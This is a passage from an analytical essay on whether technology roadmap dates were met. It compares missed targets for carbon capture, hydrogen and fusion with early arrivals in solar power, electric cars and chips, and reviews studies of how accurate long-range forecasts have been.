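A second EU fund, NER300, was meant to fill such gaps, but it got its money from selling carbon allowances. When the carbon price fell, the largest possible grant dropped from €675 million to €337 million, and the Commission finally set it at €300 million. Capture equipment for a power station cost €1.4 billion on average to build and operate under the scheme, so the largest grant covered about a fifth of the cost instead of nearly half. NER300 also normally paid only once a plant was running, so it didn't help developers raise money for construction. The fund made its only capture award in 2014, to a British project whose backers gave up after the British government cancelled its own support scheme in November 2015.

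The causes in Europe were mainly financial and political. A developer that had already run a pilot plant in Germany withdrew because the country was slow to pass a law on carbon storage, and the IEA adds that residents in parts of Europe opposed storage under land. Globally, the combined capacity of planned and operating carbon capture projects fell between 2011 and 2017 to about 60 Mt, less than half its peak. According to Power Technology, the Global CCS Institute blamed governments' focus on short-term recovery after the financial crisis.

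The people setting the dates knew about the risk. The IEA wrote in its 2009 roadmap that commercial plants would not invest in capture under the rules of the time, because capture raised their costs and lowered their output. In 2012 the European Investment Bank told the Commission that the projects' finances strongly depended on national support, which most governments had yet to define.

### Hydrogen cars and hydrogen plants

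A fuel-cell car makes its own electricity from hydrogen, and in the early 2000s governments expected it to replace the petrol car. Japan's industry ministry aimed for 50,000 fuel-cell vehicles on the road by 2010 and five million by 2020. Under the US Department of Energy's 2004 plan, carmakers would decide in 2015 whether to commercialise the technology, and cars would be in showrooms by 2020.

Toyota beat the American date, selling its Mirai fuel-cell car in Japan from the end of 2014 and in California from the following year. At the end of 2020, however, Japan had roughly 5,000 fuel-cell vehicles, a thousandth of its target, and the whole world had about 35,000. Engineers had largely done the work the roadmaps called for, but battery and plug-in hybrid cars had taken the market and numbered around ten million. Their drivers could charge at home from the existing grid, while a fuel-cell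 car was useless without a hydrogen station nearby.

In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies warned that hydrogen would probably have only minor effects on oil imports and carbon dioxide emissions over the next 25 years. Joseph Romm, a former Department of Energy official, published his own warning, *The Hype about Hydrogen*, the same year.

Most planned hydrogen plants don't get built. In 2021, developers expected to add 3.19 gigawatts of electrolysers during 2022. A year later they expected 1.55 gigawatts, and they installed 0.15. *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap* (Odenweller and Ueckerdt, 2024) tracked each of the 137 projects behind the original figure. Developers finished 2% of the capacity on time and delayed 42%, while 56% disappeared from the project database. Odenweller and Ueckerdt repeated the analysis for 2023, in case the pandemic and the European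 energy crisis had made 2022 unusual. The version published in *Nature Energy* in 2025 reports that developers finished 7% of the capacity due in 2023 on time.

Companies had committed to these dates for their own projects only a year or two ahead, so they should have been much easier to keep than a backcast for 2030. Of the capacity due in 2022 that already had a final investment decision or was under construction, 15% was on time, while none of the rest was. Odenweller and Ueckerdt suggest three main reasons for the delays, but don't test them individually. Electrolysers had become more expensive, few customers would sign contracts for costly hydrogen, and governments were slow to put support and rules in place. Most of this is a financial problem that only public money or regulation could solve. Batteries and heat pumps are also replacing hydrogen in some of the uses planners had intended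 for it.

Announcements kept growing all the same. Between 2021 and 2023 the electrolyser capacity that developers promised for 2030 rose from 153 to 441 gigawatts, which was more than 10 out of 15 climate scenarios required. On paper the world was closing in on the goal, but 97% of that capacity had no final investment decision. Without a carbon price, building all of it would have taken about $1.6 trillion in subsidies, far more than governments had announced. (The requirement itself was uncertain too. Leaving out one extreme case, the scenarios called for anything between 30 and 1,016 gigawatts in 2030.)

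In its *Global Hydrogen Review 2025*, the IEA reported that announced projects could produce up to 37 Mt of low-emissions hydrogen a year by 2030, down from 49 Mt in the previous edition. Plants that were operating, under construction or past their final investment decision accounted for only about 4 Mt of the 37 Mt.

### Fusion

ITER is an experimental reactor that seven partners, including the EU, the United States and China, are building in southern France. It is meant to show that a fusion plasma can release ten times the power used to heat it. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma, a brief test of the machine, in 2016. The 2010 schedule moved it to 2019 and the 2016 schedule to 2025. In 2024 the project's managers proposed to begin research operation in 2034. Each of these four dates was nine or ten years away when it was set.

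That comparison is slightly unfair, because the machine due to start in 2034 will be more complete than the one the managers had planned to switch on in 2025. A better comparison uses the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel a power plant would use. The 2010 schedule put this in 2027, the 2016 schedule in 2035 and the 2024 schedule in 2039, so the date slipped by twelve years over fourteen years.

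Technical and organisational problems caused most of the delay. The partners supply components instead of cash, so companies on different continents make parts that must fit together to within millimetres. Some sections of the vacuum vessel arrived with faulty edges, cracks appeared in cooling pipes, and in 2022 the French nuclear regulator held up assembly. The pandemic added to the delay. As early as 2013, a management review led by William Madia had described serious weaknesses in how the project was run and called for a realistic schedule.

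ITER's delay also holds up projects that depend on its results. A 2012 roadmap by European fusion researchers aimed to put fusion electricity on the grid by 2050, from a demonstration plant designed with the help of ITER's findings. If ITER starts using its full fuel in 2039, that leaves eleven years to collect the findings, finish the design, get a licence and build the plant. ITER itself will have taken 28 years from the agreement to the start of research. Either the 2050 date has to move, or the designers have to commit to a design before they have the ITER results they planned to use.

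Other fusion developers are not waiting for ITER. Britain's STEP programme aims to build a prototype power plant by 2040, and several private companies have promised plants in the 2030s. If any of them succeeds, ITER will not have been a necessary milestone, and its delay will matter much less for fusion power. None of them has yet produced electricity for a grid.

### Hydrogen aircraft

In September 2020 Airbus presented three designs for hydrogen-powered airliners and said such an aircraft could enter service by 2035. Three months earlier, the French government had named the same year for a carbon-neutral aircraft when it announced a €15 billion rescue package for the aerospace industry. In February 2025 the union Force Ouvrière reported that Airbus had cut the project's budget by about a quarter and had told staff the aircraft would be five to ten years late. Airbus said the hydrogen economy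 was developing more slowly than it had expected.

The date for the hydrogen aircraft had the least slack of any discussed here, because it depended on other people who were missing their own dates. Airlines would need large amounts of low-emissions hydrogen at many airports, but hydrogen producers were waiting for customers such as airlines. Regulators would also have to write safety rules for hydrogen. The aircraft itself is hard to build. Liquid hydrogen has to stay at about −253°C and takes up roughly four times as much space as kerosene with the same energy, so the tanks don't fit in the wings.

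Reuters reported in June 2021 that Airbus itself had told EU officials that most airliners would still rely on conventional jet engines until at least 2050, with hydrogen limited at first to smaller, shorter-range aircraft. This was consistent with the 2035 date, but a reader who saw only the launch announcement could easily have expected hydrogen to play a much larger role.

### Did the dates fail because the policies never came?

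Roadmap makers can reply that they described what had to happen by 2020 if governments acted, and governments didn't act, so the outcome doesn't show whether the dates were accurate.

For carbon capture the reply is largely right, because far less public money reached large plants than the 2009 roadmap called for. The roadmap called for $5 billion to $6.5 billion a year for demonstration projects between 2010 and 2020, including support for developing countries, or at least $50 billion in total. Governments had announced over $26 billion by the middle of 2010, according to World Coal's *Increased Government-industry cooperation essential to meet the G8 CCS technology target*. The IEA later found that about $2.8 billion in public grants had gone into the 15 large plants that opened after 2010 and one that failed, which is about a tenth of what governments had announced and a twentieth of what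 the roadmap called for.

Policy has also worked where it gave companies a lasting reason to store carbon dioxide. Norway introduced a tax on offshore emissions in 1991, and by 1996 the operator of the Sleipner gas field was injecting the field's carbon dioxide under the seabed. The operator had to remove the carbon dioxide from the gas anyway, which kept the extra cost of storing it low.

Even projects that got money could fail. The American company Southern spent about $7.5 billion on a coal plant with carbon capture in Kemper County, Mississippi, after an initial estimate of around $3 billion. Federal grants and charges on customers' electricity bills helped fund construction. The company could not get the equipment that turned coal into gas to work reliably, and in 2017, with natural gas cheap, it gave up on coal. More support would have kept the project going for longer, but it wouldn't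 have made the 2009 dates feasible for that design.

Europe's recovery programme allows a closer comparison, because it funded both offshore wind and carbon capture during the same economic crisis. It granted €565 million to nine wind projects and had paid out €255 million of that by the end of 2017. Four were complete, three were late but still going, and two had ended early. The European Court of Auditors described wind as a fast-developing sector by then. Both technologies had grants, but wind farms could also sell electricity, often at a price that governments guaranteed for decades, while the capture projects relied on a carbon price that halved in a year. The capture developers mainly lacked a reliable income after construction, and a roadmap that lists "funding" as its condition leaves this out.

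Outside carbon capture, a lack of policy support is a weaker explanation for missed dates. ITER has had an international treaty and many billions in public money behind it, but its dates slipped because the machine was harder to build and manage than its planners had allowed for. Japan subsidised both fuel-cell cars and the stations to fill them, but drivers bought other kinds of car. Of the hydrogen plant capacity due in 2022 that investors had already committed money to, only 15% was finished on time. No policy that a roadmap could reasonably have asked for would have prevented all of these delays.

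The reply also doesn't help anyone who used the date to make a decision. A pipeline company that had built for 300 Mt a year in 2020 would have lost its money whether the engineers or the finance ministries were to blame. To plan for that year, it needed to estimate how likely the policies were, and it could have used evidence such as the doubts about Congress in 2008 and the carbon price from 2011.

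The European carbon price eventually rose to between €65 and €90 in late 2021. Norway opened the first dedicated storage hub for other companies' carbon dioxide in 2025, and the Global CCS Institute now counts 21 projects under construction in Europe, more than in any other region. DNV expects cement and chemical plants to become the largest users of carbon capture there, rather than the power stations that Europe's leaders had in mind in 2008.

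## When have roadmap dates been met or beaten?

The IEA's *Technology Roadmap Solar photovoltaic energy* came out in 2010, a year after the agency's carbon capture roadmap. Both roadmaps belonged to the same series, started from the same goal and used the same kind of model. In 2020 the world had nearly four times the solar capacity that the agency had called for, but 13% of the carbon capture capacity.

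### Solar power

*Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026* (IEA PVPS, 2026) gives the world's solar capacity in gigawatts (GW) at the end of every year since 2010. IEA PVPS is a research programme legally separate from the IEA's secretariat. Capacity was 2,974 GW at the end of 2025 and, according to de l’Epine (2026), had passed 3,000 GW by April 2026. The table compares the IEA's roadmaps with these figures.

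| Roadmap | Capacity | Roadmap date | Reached | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 200 GW | 2020 | 2015 | 5 |
| 2010 | 900 GW | 2030 | 2021 | 9 |
| 2010 | 2,000 GW | 2040 | 2024 | 16 |
| 2010 | 3,000 GW | 2050 | early 2026 | 24 |
| 2014 | 1,700 GW | 2030 | early 2024 | 6 |
| 2014 | 4,670 GW | 2050 | about 2028, at the 2025 pace | about 22 |

Most of the error came from the assumed growth rate. The solar market had been growing by about 40% a year, and the agency assumed this would drop to 17% in the 2010s and 11% in the 2020s. Yearly installations grew by 24% a year from 2010 to 2020 and by 37% a year from 2020 to 2025. The 2010 roadmap projected that the world would be adding more than 100 GW a year by 2030, a rate it reached by 2017.

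Falling prices kept the growth going. Engineers describe them with a learning curve,

*price = starting price × (cumulative output / starting output)^(−b),*

in which every doubling of cumulative output cuts the price by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Cheaper panels bring in more buyers, and the extra output makes panels cheaper again, so an analyst who sets growth too low will also set prices too high. IEA's *Technology Roadmap Solar Photovoltaic Energy 2014 edition* (2014) used such a curve to predict panel prices of 30 to 40 cents per watt by 2035. Buyers were paying that by about 2017.

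The learning curve doesn't explain the whole fall in price, though. A common estimate of the learning rate for solar panels is 20%. At that rate, the between seven and eight doublings of capacity from 2008 to 2025 would have cut the price from $4 per watt to about 70 cents, but it fell to about 10 cents. A silicon shortage had pushed up the 2008 price, which explains part of the difference. Chinese factories can also now make more panels than the world installs, and IEA PVPS puts manufacturers' cumulative losses since early 2024 at almost $5 billion. Some of solar's lead therefore depends on prices that manufacturers cannot sustain. The trade body SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall in 2026, according to PV Tech, but still forecasts 6,600 GW by 2030.

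It is hard to say whether the IEA's dates were requirements or forecasts. The 2010 roadmap uses "envisions", "assumes" and "forecasts" for its capacities within a few pages, and describes its milestone dates as "indicative of relative urgency, rather than as absolutes". The dates were easily met as requirements but were very poor as forecasts. The agency's explicit forecast in the 2014 edition was also very poor. The agency expected capacity to exceed 400 GW by 2020, probably, and thought it might reach 515 GW, but the actual figure was 780 GW.

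The roadmap's stated conditions also turned out to be wrong. The Breakthrough Institute's *Not Solar Fast* objected to commentators who read the 2014 roadmap as a prediction, and pointed out that its vision assumed global carbon prices of $46 a tonne in 2020 and $115 in 2030. No global carbon price was introduced, but solar power still passed the roadmap's solar figure for 2030 six years early. Governments had supported solar power in other ways, mainly by guaranteeing prices for solar electricity, and the Chinese government had backed the factories.

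Solar is also ahead of the 2010 roadmap in electricity, but by slightly less than in capacity. The roadmap projected that 3,000 GW would generate 4,500 terawatt-hours a year, but IEA PVPS estimates that the panels in place at the end of 2025 can generate about 3,400. Each kilowatt of panels yields about a quarter less than the agency assumed. At the 2025 pace of installation, the world would have enough panels to generate 4,500 terawatt-hours a year in 2027, 23 years early.

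Other bodies set different dates for the same technology, with mixed results. A European plan of the time projected 400 GW in Europe by 2020, but Europe reached that level around the start of 2025, four years late. China's 2007 target for 2020 was 1.8 GW, and it had about 250 GW that year.

### Electric cars

Governments mostly missed their early targets for electric cars. The United States wanted a million on the road by 2015 and reached that number in 2018. Germany wanted a million by 2020 and reached it in 2021. A group of governments working with the IEA hoped for 20 million worldwide by 2020, but there were only about 10 million that year. But because the fleet was growing by more than half each year, it passed 20 million in 2022, less than two years late.

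Electric car sales in China have since run ahead of the country's plans. In 2020 the government aimed for electric cars to make up about 20% of car sales in 2025, and a roadmap from the country's society of automotive engineers put the share at over 50% in 2035. The share passed 20% in 2022. It was almost 55% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), which counts plug-in hybrids as electric.

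The same report puts electric cars' share of sales in 2025 at 25% worldwide, 28% in Europe, just under 10% in the United States and less than 3% in Japan. According to InsideEVs' *What EV Slowdown?*, the American share was 2% in 2020. In the first half of 2026, electric cars made up 24% of world sales. The IEA's *Electric Car Markets in a Time of Uncertainty* (2026) projects 29% for the whole year and more than 60% in China.

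Norway set a target of selling only zero-emission cars in 2025. About 97% of cars sold that year were electric, including just under 2% that were plug-in hybrids, which is close enough that most people would say Norway met the date. Britain required 28% of new cars in 2025 to be zero-emission. The actual share was 23%, but carmakers complied with the law by borrowing credits from future years. In the United States, electric car sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 45% lower than a year earlier, after Congress ended the tax credit for buyers.

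These figures are all shares of sales. Cars are replaced slowly, so only about 5% of the cars on the world's roads are electric, and about 13% in China.

### Computer chips

A chip factory prints circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. To print finer lines, it needs sharper exposure machines, purer chemicals, flatter wafers and new design software, nearly all of which come from other companies. The chip industry's roadmap gave those companies a date by which each had to be ready.

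The 1991 workshop had looked one generation ahead, to 2000. According to Kerr and Phaal, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, took over in 1992 and brought 178 people together in 11 working groups to plan five generations. The association published more national editions in 1994 and 1997. In 1998 the industry's associations in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan agreed to take part, and the first International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) followed in 1999. Thousands of people worked on the ITRS over the years, writing a new edition every odd year until 2015 and updating it in even years.

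The dates came from Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. To fit twice as many into the same area, a manufacturer has to shrink the lines to about 0.7 of their width, since 0.7 × 0.7 is about a half. If a doubling takes T years, the line width in year t is

*width(t) = width(t₀) × 2^(−(t − t₀)/2T).*

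The 2001 edition started from 130 nanometres in 2001 and allowed three years for each doubling, which gives 23 nanometres in 2016; the edition printed 22. The working groups then backcast from these extrapolated figures. They took each line width and its year as fixed and worked out how precise the exposure machines had to be by then, how flat the wafers had to be, and how few defects there could be. Where nobody knew how to meet a requirement, they coloured the cell red. Suppliers used the first six years of the table to plan products, and researchers used years six to fifteen to choose problems.

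Companies had good reason to follow the schedule. Suppose a toolmaker can spend $100 million to be ready for the next generation and will earn $250 million if everyone else is ready too. It should invest only if it thinks the chance of everyone else being ready is above 40%. If ten other suppliers are each 90% likely to be on time, independently, the chance that all ten are is 35%, and the toolmaker should wait. If each is 95% likely, the chance is 60%, and it should invest. All the suppliers are making the same calculation about one another, so a small change in their expectations can decide whether the generation arrives. A date that everyone has read and helped to write can raise those expectations enough to make the suppliers invest, which makes the date more likely to be met.

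For about a decade, chipmakers did better than the schedule. Successive editions gave these dates for three generations (the later editions call the last two 90 and 65 nanometres):

| Edition | 130 nanometres | 100 nanometres | 70 nanometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 | 2007 | 2010 |
| 1997 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 1999 | 2002 | 2005 | 2008 |
| 2001 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |

Intel was selling 130-nanometre chips in 2001 and 90-nanometre chips in 2004, each three years ahead of the 1994 roadmap. A likely reason is that every company knew its rivals had the same roadmap and tried to be a year ahead of it, and the faster pace then became the requirement in the next edition.

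It is unclear how much of this the roadmap caused. Chips had been improving at a similar rate for decades before 1991, and competition between Intel and its rivals might have sped up progress without a shared roadmap. The generation names also became less reliable. Companies kept naming each generation as 0.7 times the size of the last after the lines on the chips had stopped shrinking at that rate, which made the schedule easier to meet.

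### Chip dates that failed

Some dates were missed even though the whole industry had planned around them. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) prints circuits with light of a much shorter wavelength, 13.5 nanometres instead of 193. In 2001 a consortium led by Intel showed a prototype machine and expected chipmakers to be using EUV by the middle of the decade. Samsung and TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production with it in 2018 and 2019, about thirteen years late. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum with mirrors, and a laser produces the light by hitting droplets of tin some 50,000 times a second. A factory needs about 250 watts of this light, but early machines produced only around 10. Neither belief in the date nor money could solve that problem, although in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC put more than a billion euros into research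 at ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines.

Manufacturers kept producing new generations of chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. They put water between the lens and the wafer to get a sharper image from the older light source, and printed the finest layers in several passes. EUV became necessary more than ten years after it first seemed to be.

The chip industry never adopted 450-millimetre wafers. It had moved to 300-millimetre wafers around 2001, and in 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to aim for a 450-millimetre pilot line in 2012. The larger wafer has 2.25 times the area, which makes each chip cheaper. But the toolmakers would have had to redesign almost every machine in the factory, while most of the savings would have gone to three or four customers. The toolmakers had also waited years to earn back what they spent on the 300-millimetre change. ASML suspended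 its work in 2013, and the others gradually withdrew.

The worst numerical miss was in clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second. The 2001 edition projected 6.7 gigahertz (billion steps per second) for 2007 and almost 29 for 2016. Processors in personal computers ran at about 3 gigahertz in 2007 and 4 in 2016. A chip's heat is roughly proportional to its clock speed and to the square of its voltage, so designers could raise the speed without overheating the chip as long as each generation ran at a lower voltage. Around 2004 the voltage stopped falling because lowering it further would have made transistors leak too much current. Manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip instead of relying on higher clock speeds.

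The ITRS coordinated about twenty makers of the most advanced chips in 2001, but by 2015 only four were left: Intel, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. These four could settle their plans directly with ASML and a few other suppliers, and had little wish to share them with each other. Phone makers and data-centre owners also now wanted chips that suited their products, so halving the size of the transistor again was no longer everyone's goal. The last edition of the roadmap forecast that shrinking transistors would stop making economic sense after about 2021 and that manufacturers would stack them instead. Kerr and Phaal note that the roadmap's successor, run by the engineers' institute IEEE, starts from applications and systems.

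### What the successes have in common

Solar panels, car batteries and chips are small, and factories make them by the million, so engineers can try out an improvement within weeks. The designer of a carbon capture plant may have to wait ten years to try one in the next plant. Concentrating solar power, which uses mirrors to heat a fluid and drive a turbine, also runs on sunlight but only pays in large plants. In 2010 the IEA expected it to compete by 2020 in the sunniest places, and its roadmap for the technology called for 148 GW by that year, but developers had built about 6 GW by then. Small units don't guarantee success, however. Thin-film panels, which manufacturers coat onto glass instead of slicing from silicon, are as small as ordinary ones, and analysts expected their market share to grow, but it fell from about 15% in 2009 to about 10% in 2013.

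A steady fall in cost is not enough for a technology to meet its roadmap date. Electricity from concentrating solar plants became about two-thirds cheaper between 2010 and 2020, but electricity from ordinary solar panels became cheaper still, and customers chose that instead. A roadmap that tracks only one technology's costs will miss this, because the date depends on how those costs compare with its competitors'.

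Measuring progress by one number that anyone can check, such as gigawatts or nanometres, also seems to help, because suppliers can then see whether the plan is on course. But a single number also makes it easy to extend a trend past the point where the physics changes. Clock speed, for example, rose for thirty years and then stopped.

Coordination among a few companies worked for the chip generations. It failed for the 450-millimetre wafer, even though only three customers and a handful of toolmakers were involved, because they had no way to share the cost. Solar power had almost no coordination. Nearly 40 countries each installed at least a gigawatt in 2025, and manufacturers were undercutting one another to the point of ruin.

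Frequent revision is perhaps the weakest explanation for why roadmap dates are met or beaten. The ITRS working groups reviewed their tables every year, yet kept moving back the dates for EUV and the larger wafer. The IEA revised its solar roadmap after four years, and its figures were still far too low. Revision gives readers a better date, but it doesn't help with decisions they already made using the old one.

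The explanation that fits these cases best is that each step paid for the next. People would buy a slightly cheaper panel or a slightly faster chip right away and use it with the grid or computer they already had. EUV and the 450-millimetre wafer could earn nothing until every part was finished, and hydrogen plants likewise wait for pipelines and customers. But faster processors also sold well every year until they produced too much heat, and the European solar plan missed its date even though the same panels were on sale. With so few cases, all chosen because their outcomes are known, this explanation is only a reason to examine a date more closely.

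### The cost of arriving early

A technology that arrives early still creates an error for anyone who planned by the later date, even if the early arrival is welcome for cutting emissions. Spain's government expected about 0.4 GW of solar power by 2010 and guaranteed developers high prices for decades. By the end of 2008 they had built 3.4 GW. The government limited new projects and later cut the payments to plants already running. Foreign investors then took it to arbitration and won awards of more than a billion euros.

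Until 2011, a German technical rule from a time when the country had little solar power made the equipment connecting panels to the grid switch off automatically if the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 hertz. Once there were millions of panels, a small disturbance could have cut off a large part of the country's supply at once. According to the IEA, a 2012 law set a deadline of the end of 2014 for refitting existing systems. Italy ordered a similar refit by March 2013, and the demand overwhelmed suppliers of the protective equipment.

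Grids are now the main bottleneck in a growing number of countries. A transmission line can take a decade to plan and build, so a grid company that expected 900 GW of solar worldwide in 2030 had no reason to start early enough to be ready in 2021. IEA PVPS reports an increase in the hours when operators have to turn panels off or electricity prices fall below zero. Both reduce what the next solar farm can earn.

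Solar panel prices fell faster than some companies had bet they would, and those companies were ruined. The American firm Solyndra designed thin-film tubes that needed no silicon, which made sense while silicon was scarce. It borrowed $535 million under a federal guarantee in 2009 and went bankrupt in 2011, after ordinary panels had become far cheaper. Governments may have made a similar mistake if they believed the IEA's roadmaps of 2009 and 2010, which gave them reason to plan on coal plants with carbon capture for power that cheap solar could partly have supplied.

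The same kind of error may now be hurting carmakers. Companies that mainly build combustion cars still have about 98% of combustion sales, but only about 55% of electric sales, according to the IEA. Chinese manufacturers, many of which started with batteries or electric models, have production costs around 35% below those in advanced economies. A company that had planned for half of China's car buyers to choose electric cars in 2035 would have had its new models ready ten years too late.

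## How accurate are such dates overall, and does planning backwards help?

No study appears to have collected the dates produced by backcasting and measured their overall accuracy. In *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling*, Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) found it striking how rarely forecasters look back at their own work. Backcasters have even less reason to do so, since they don't claim to predict anything. Carbon capture, solar power and the other cases above can't be used to estimate average accuracy either, since people write about such cases because of how they turned out.

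*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* is the closest attempt, but it estimates future success instead of counting past success. It covers eight technologies that come in modular units, including solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars, in 39 countries. The researchers produced up to 72 probabilistic projections for each technology in each country. They tested these by hindcasting, which means projecting from old data and comparing the results with what has happened since. The method could show, while there is still time to act, which required levels of adoption are unlikely to be reached, but only for technologies that already have several years of data.

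*State of Climate Action 2025*, from the World Resources Institute and other organisations, compares current progress with benchmarks derived from the 1.5°C limit. None of its 45 indicators was on track for 2030. Six were moving in the right direction at more than half the required pace, 29 needed at least to double their pace, five were moving in the wrong direction, and five lacked data. If each benchmark had an even chance of being met on time, about 20 of the 40 indicators with data should have been on track. The result confirms that readers should not treat such benchmarks as forecasts, though they may still be correct as requirements.

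Electric cars' share of sales had been the only indicator on track in the 2023 edition. The analysts downgraded it because growth had slowed, particularly in Europe and the United States. The share had risen from 4.4% in 2020 to 22% in 2024. An S-curve through those two points, levelling off at 100%, reaches 31% in 2025 and about 80% in 2030, above the 2030 benchmark of at least 75%. But the actual share in 2025 was 25%, and a curve through 2024 and 2025 reaches only about 43% in 2030. Whether an indicator is "on track" can therefore depend on which years the analyst uses to measure its growth.

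### How often dated forecasts come true

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only two, its method and its time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the time horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late and still count.

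Members of the same research group applied this rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead, in documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts about technology, population, the economy and other subjects, and could check 435 of them. About 35% of those checked were successful.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much higher figure. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to score each from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Albright did something similar in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) for a famous list of innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener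 expected by 2000.

| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | 300 technology forecasts | Event within 30% of the forecast's length, early or late | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts, ten or more years ahead | The same rule, or the forecaster's own range | 35% overall, 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 | A fully tested system, a product on sale or experimental use by 2020 | Average score 0.76 |
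| *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* | 100 forecasts made in 1967 for 2000 | A panel judged them good and timely | Fewer than half |

Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the scoring rules. The 30% rule counts a technology that arrives much too early as a failure. The Army scientists accepted any arrival by 2020, which is closer to how a required date works, but they asked for only one working system anywhere in the world. By that standard, "power stations will capture carbon dioxide by 2020" would have been entirely true, because two had been equipped to do so, although the IEA's roadmap called for 38.

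Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' conditions, so "It is possible, if research succeeds" became a plain statement that the technology would exist by 2020. This makes scoring easier, but it treats cautious and confident forecasts as the same claim. Some of the 81 statements also contradicted each other. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another predicted none, so one of them was almost certain to be right.

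The studies agree most on which technologies are easier to forecast. In the Army study, forecasts about sensing, communications and command averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communications correct, but less than half of those in the other fields. Fye and colleagues also found computers and robots easier to forecast than other technologies. Albright attributes the difference to the long, steady trends in cost and capability that computing already had by 1967, but Kott and Perconti consider the reasons far from obvious.

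### What the scores leave out

The studies disagree about whether a longer horizon makes a forecast less accurate. In the earlier study, success fell from 38% to 14% beyond ten years, but Mullins found 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The 30% rule helps explain why the longest forecasts did no worse than the shorter ones, because a thirty-year forecast can be nine years early or late and still count as a success.

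They also disagree about experts. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. In Mullins's data, only 19 of 58 expert forecasts had come true at any date, compared with 52 of 78 forecasts from quantitative trends. Almost all the expert forecasts came from a single study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964, so the difference may reflect that study more than experts in general.

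Mullins also reports that long-term forecasts are as likely to be too late as too early. This finding covers only the 236 forecasts whose events had happened, because the other 187 in the statistical sample have no actual date to compare. The 19 expert forecasts that came true did so six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious, but two-thirds of what they predicted had not happened at all. Some of the 187 described conditions, such as a rate of economic growth, so they can't all count as late. Even so, a company waiting for the predicted events would have been disappointed far more often than the timing figures suggest.

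The claim that every method did better than guessing is even weaker. Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and tested whether each method did significantly worse. Expert forecasts succeeded 17% of the time, which was not significantly worse, and the report counts them among the methods that beat guessing. But a test for whether a method is worse than guessing can't show that it is better.

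In *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that commissioned the Mullins study, also warns against drawing major conclusions from the results. Forecasters in the past seldom gave probabilities, so nobody can tell whether someone who was right half the time was 50% or 90% sure. Nobody knows how hard the questions were either, because there is no simple method to compare the forecasts with. Few forecasters expected anyone to check their work, so they had little incentive to be accurate.

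Open Philanthropy also objects that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when an event would first occur. A 1972 forecast put the carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. The level that year was about 370, and it reached 380 around 2005. The 30% rule allows a 28-year forecast to be off by more than eight years, so this one would count as a success, though a scientist interested in the level in 2000 might well call it a miss. The same problem arises with forecasts of anything that changes slowly and steadily.

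Despite these objections, the evidence still supports two modest conclusions. Dated forecasts more than ten years ahead are often wrong by many years, and forecasters who extend a measured trend probably do better than those who rely on opinion. None of the studies gives a success rate that a reader could apply to a required date.

### Energy demand and technology costs

Energy backcasts also depend on estimates of how much energy people will use and what equipment will cost. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared dozens of forecasts of American energy use in 2000, made mostly in the 1970s, with the actual figure of 105 exajoules, which was at the very bottom of the forecast range. The forecasters had not expected the economy to respond to the oil shocks by using energy so much more efficiently, and they had underestimated how uncertain their figures were.

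Craig and colleagues doubt that accuracy is the right test for such work. We can be highly confident in a model only if the structure of the system stays constant over time and under conditions that the model leaves out, which is true of satellite orbits but not of economies. A forecast of energy shortages may also turn out wrong because people acted on it, in which case it was useful. This is a reasonable defence of making forecasts, but it doesn't help a planner decide how many power stations to build.

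Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared past expert estimates of the costs of six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. They did the same for forecasts from models that extended past cost trends, either over time or with the amount built, using only data from before each forecast's starting year. The models' forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges included the actual cost more often. Yet all the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

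The researchers think the likely cause was a structural change in the energy sector, driven by policies and social and market forces. They caution in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that they studied only one period and a group of related technologies. If solar panels and batteries become cheaper for the same reasons, the six technologies provide less evidence than six independent cases would.

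A larger test supports the use of trends. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tried six formulas on the past costs of 62 technologies and found that Wright's law, the learning curve described earlier for solar panels, gave the best forecasts. But an analyst also has to know how fast production will grow to turn a learning curve into a date, and the IEA's solar roadmaps were most wrong about growth.

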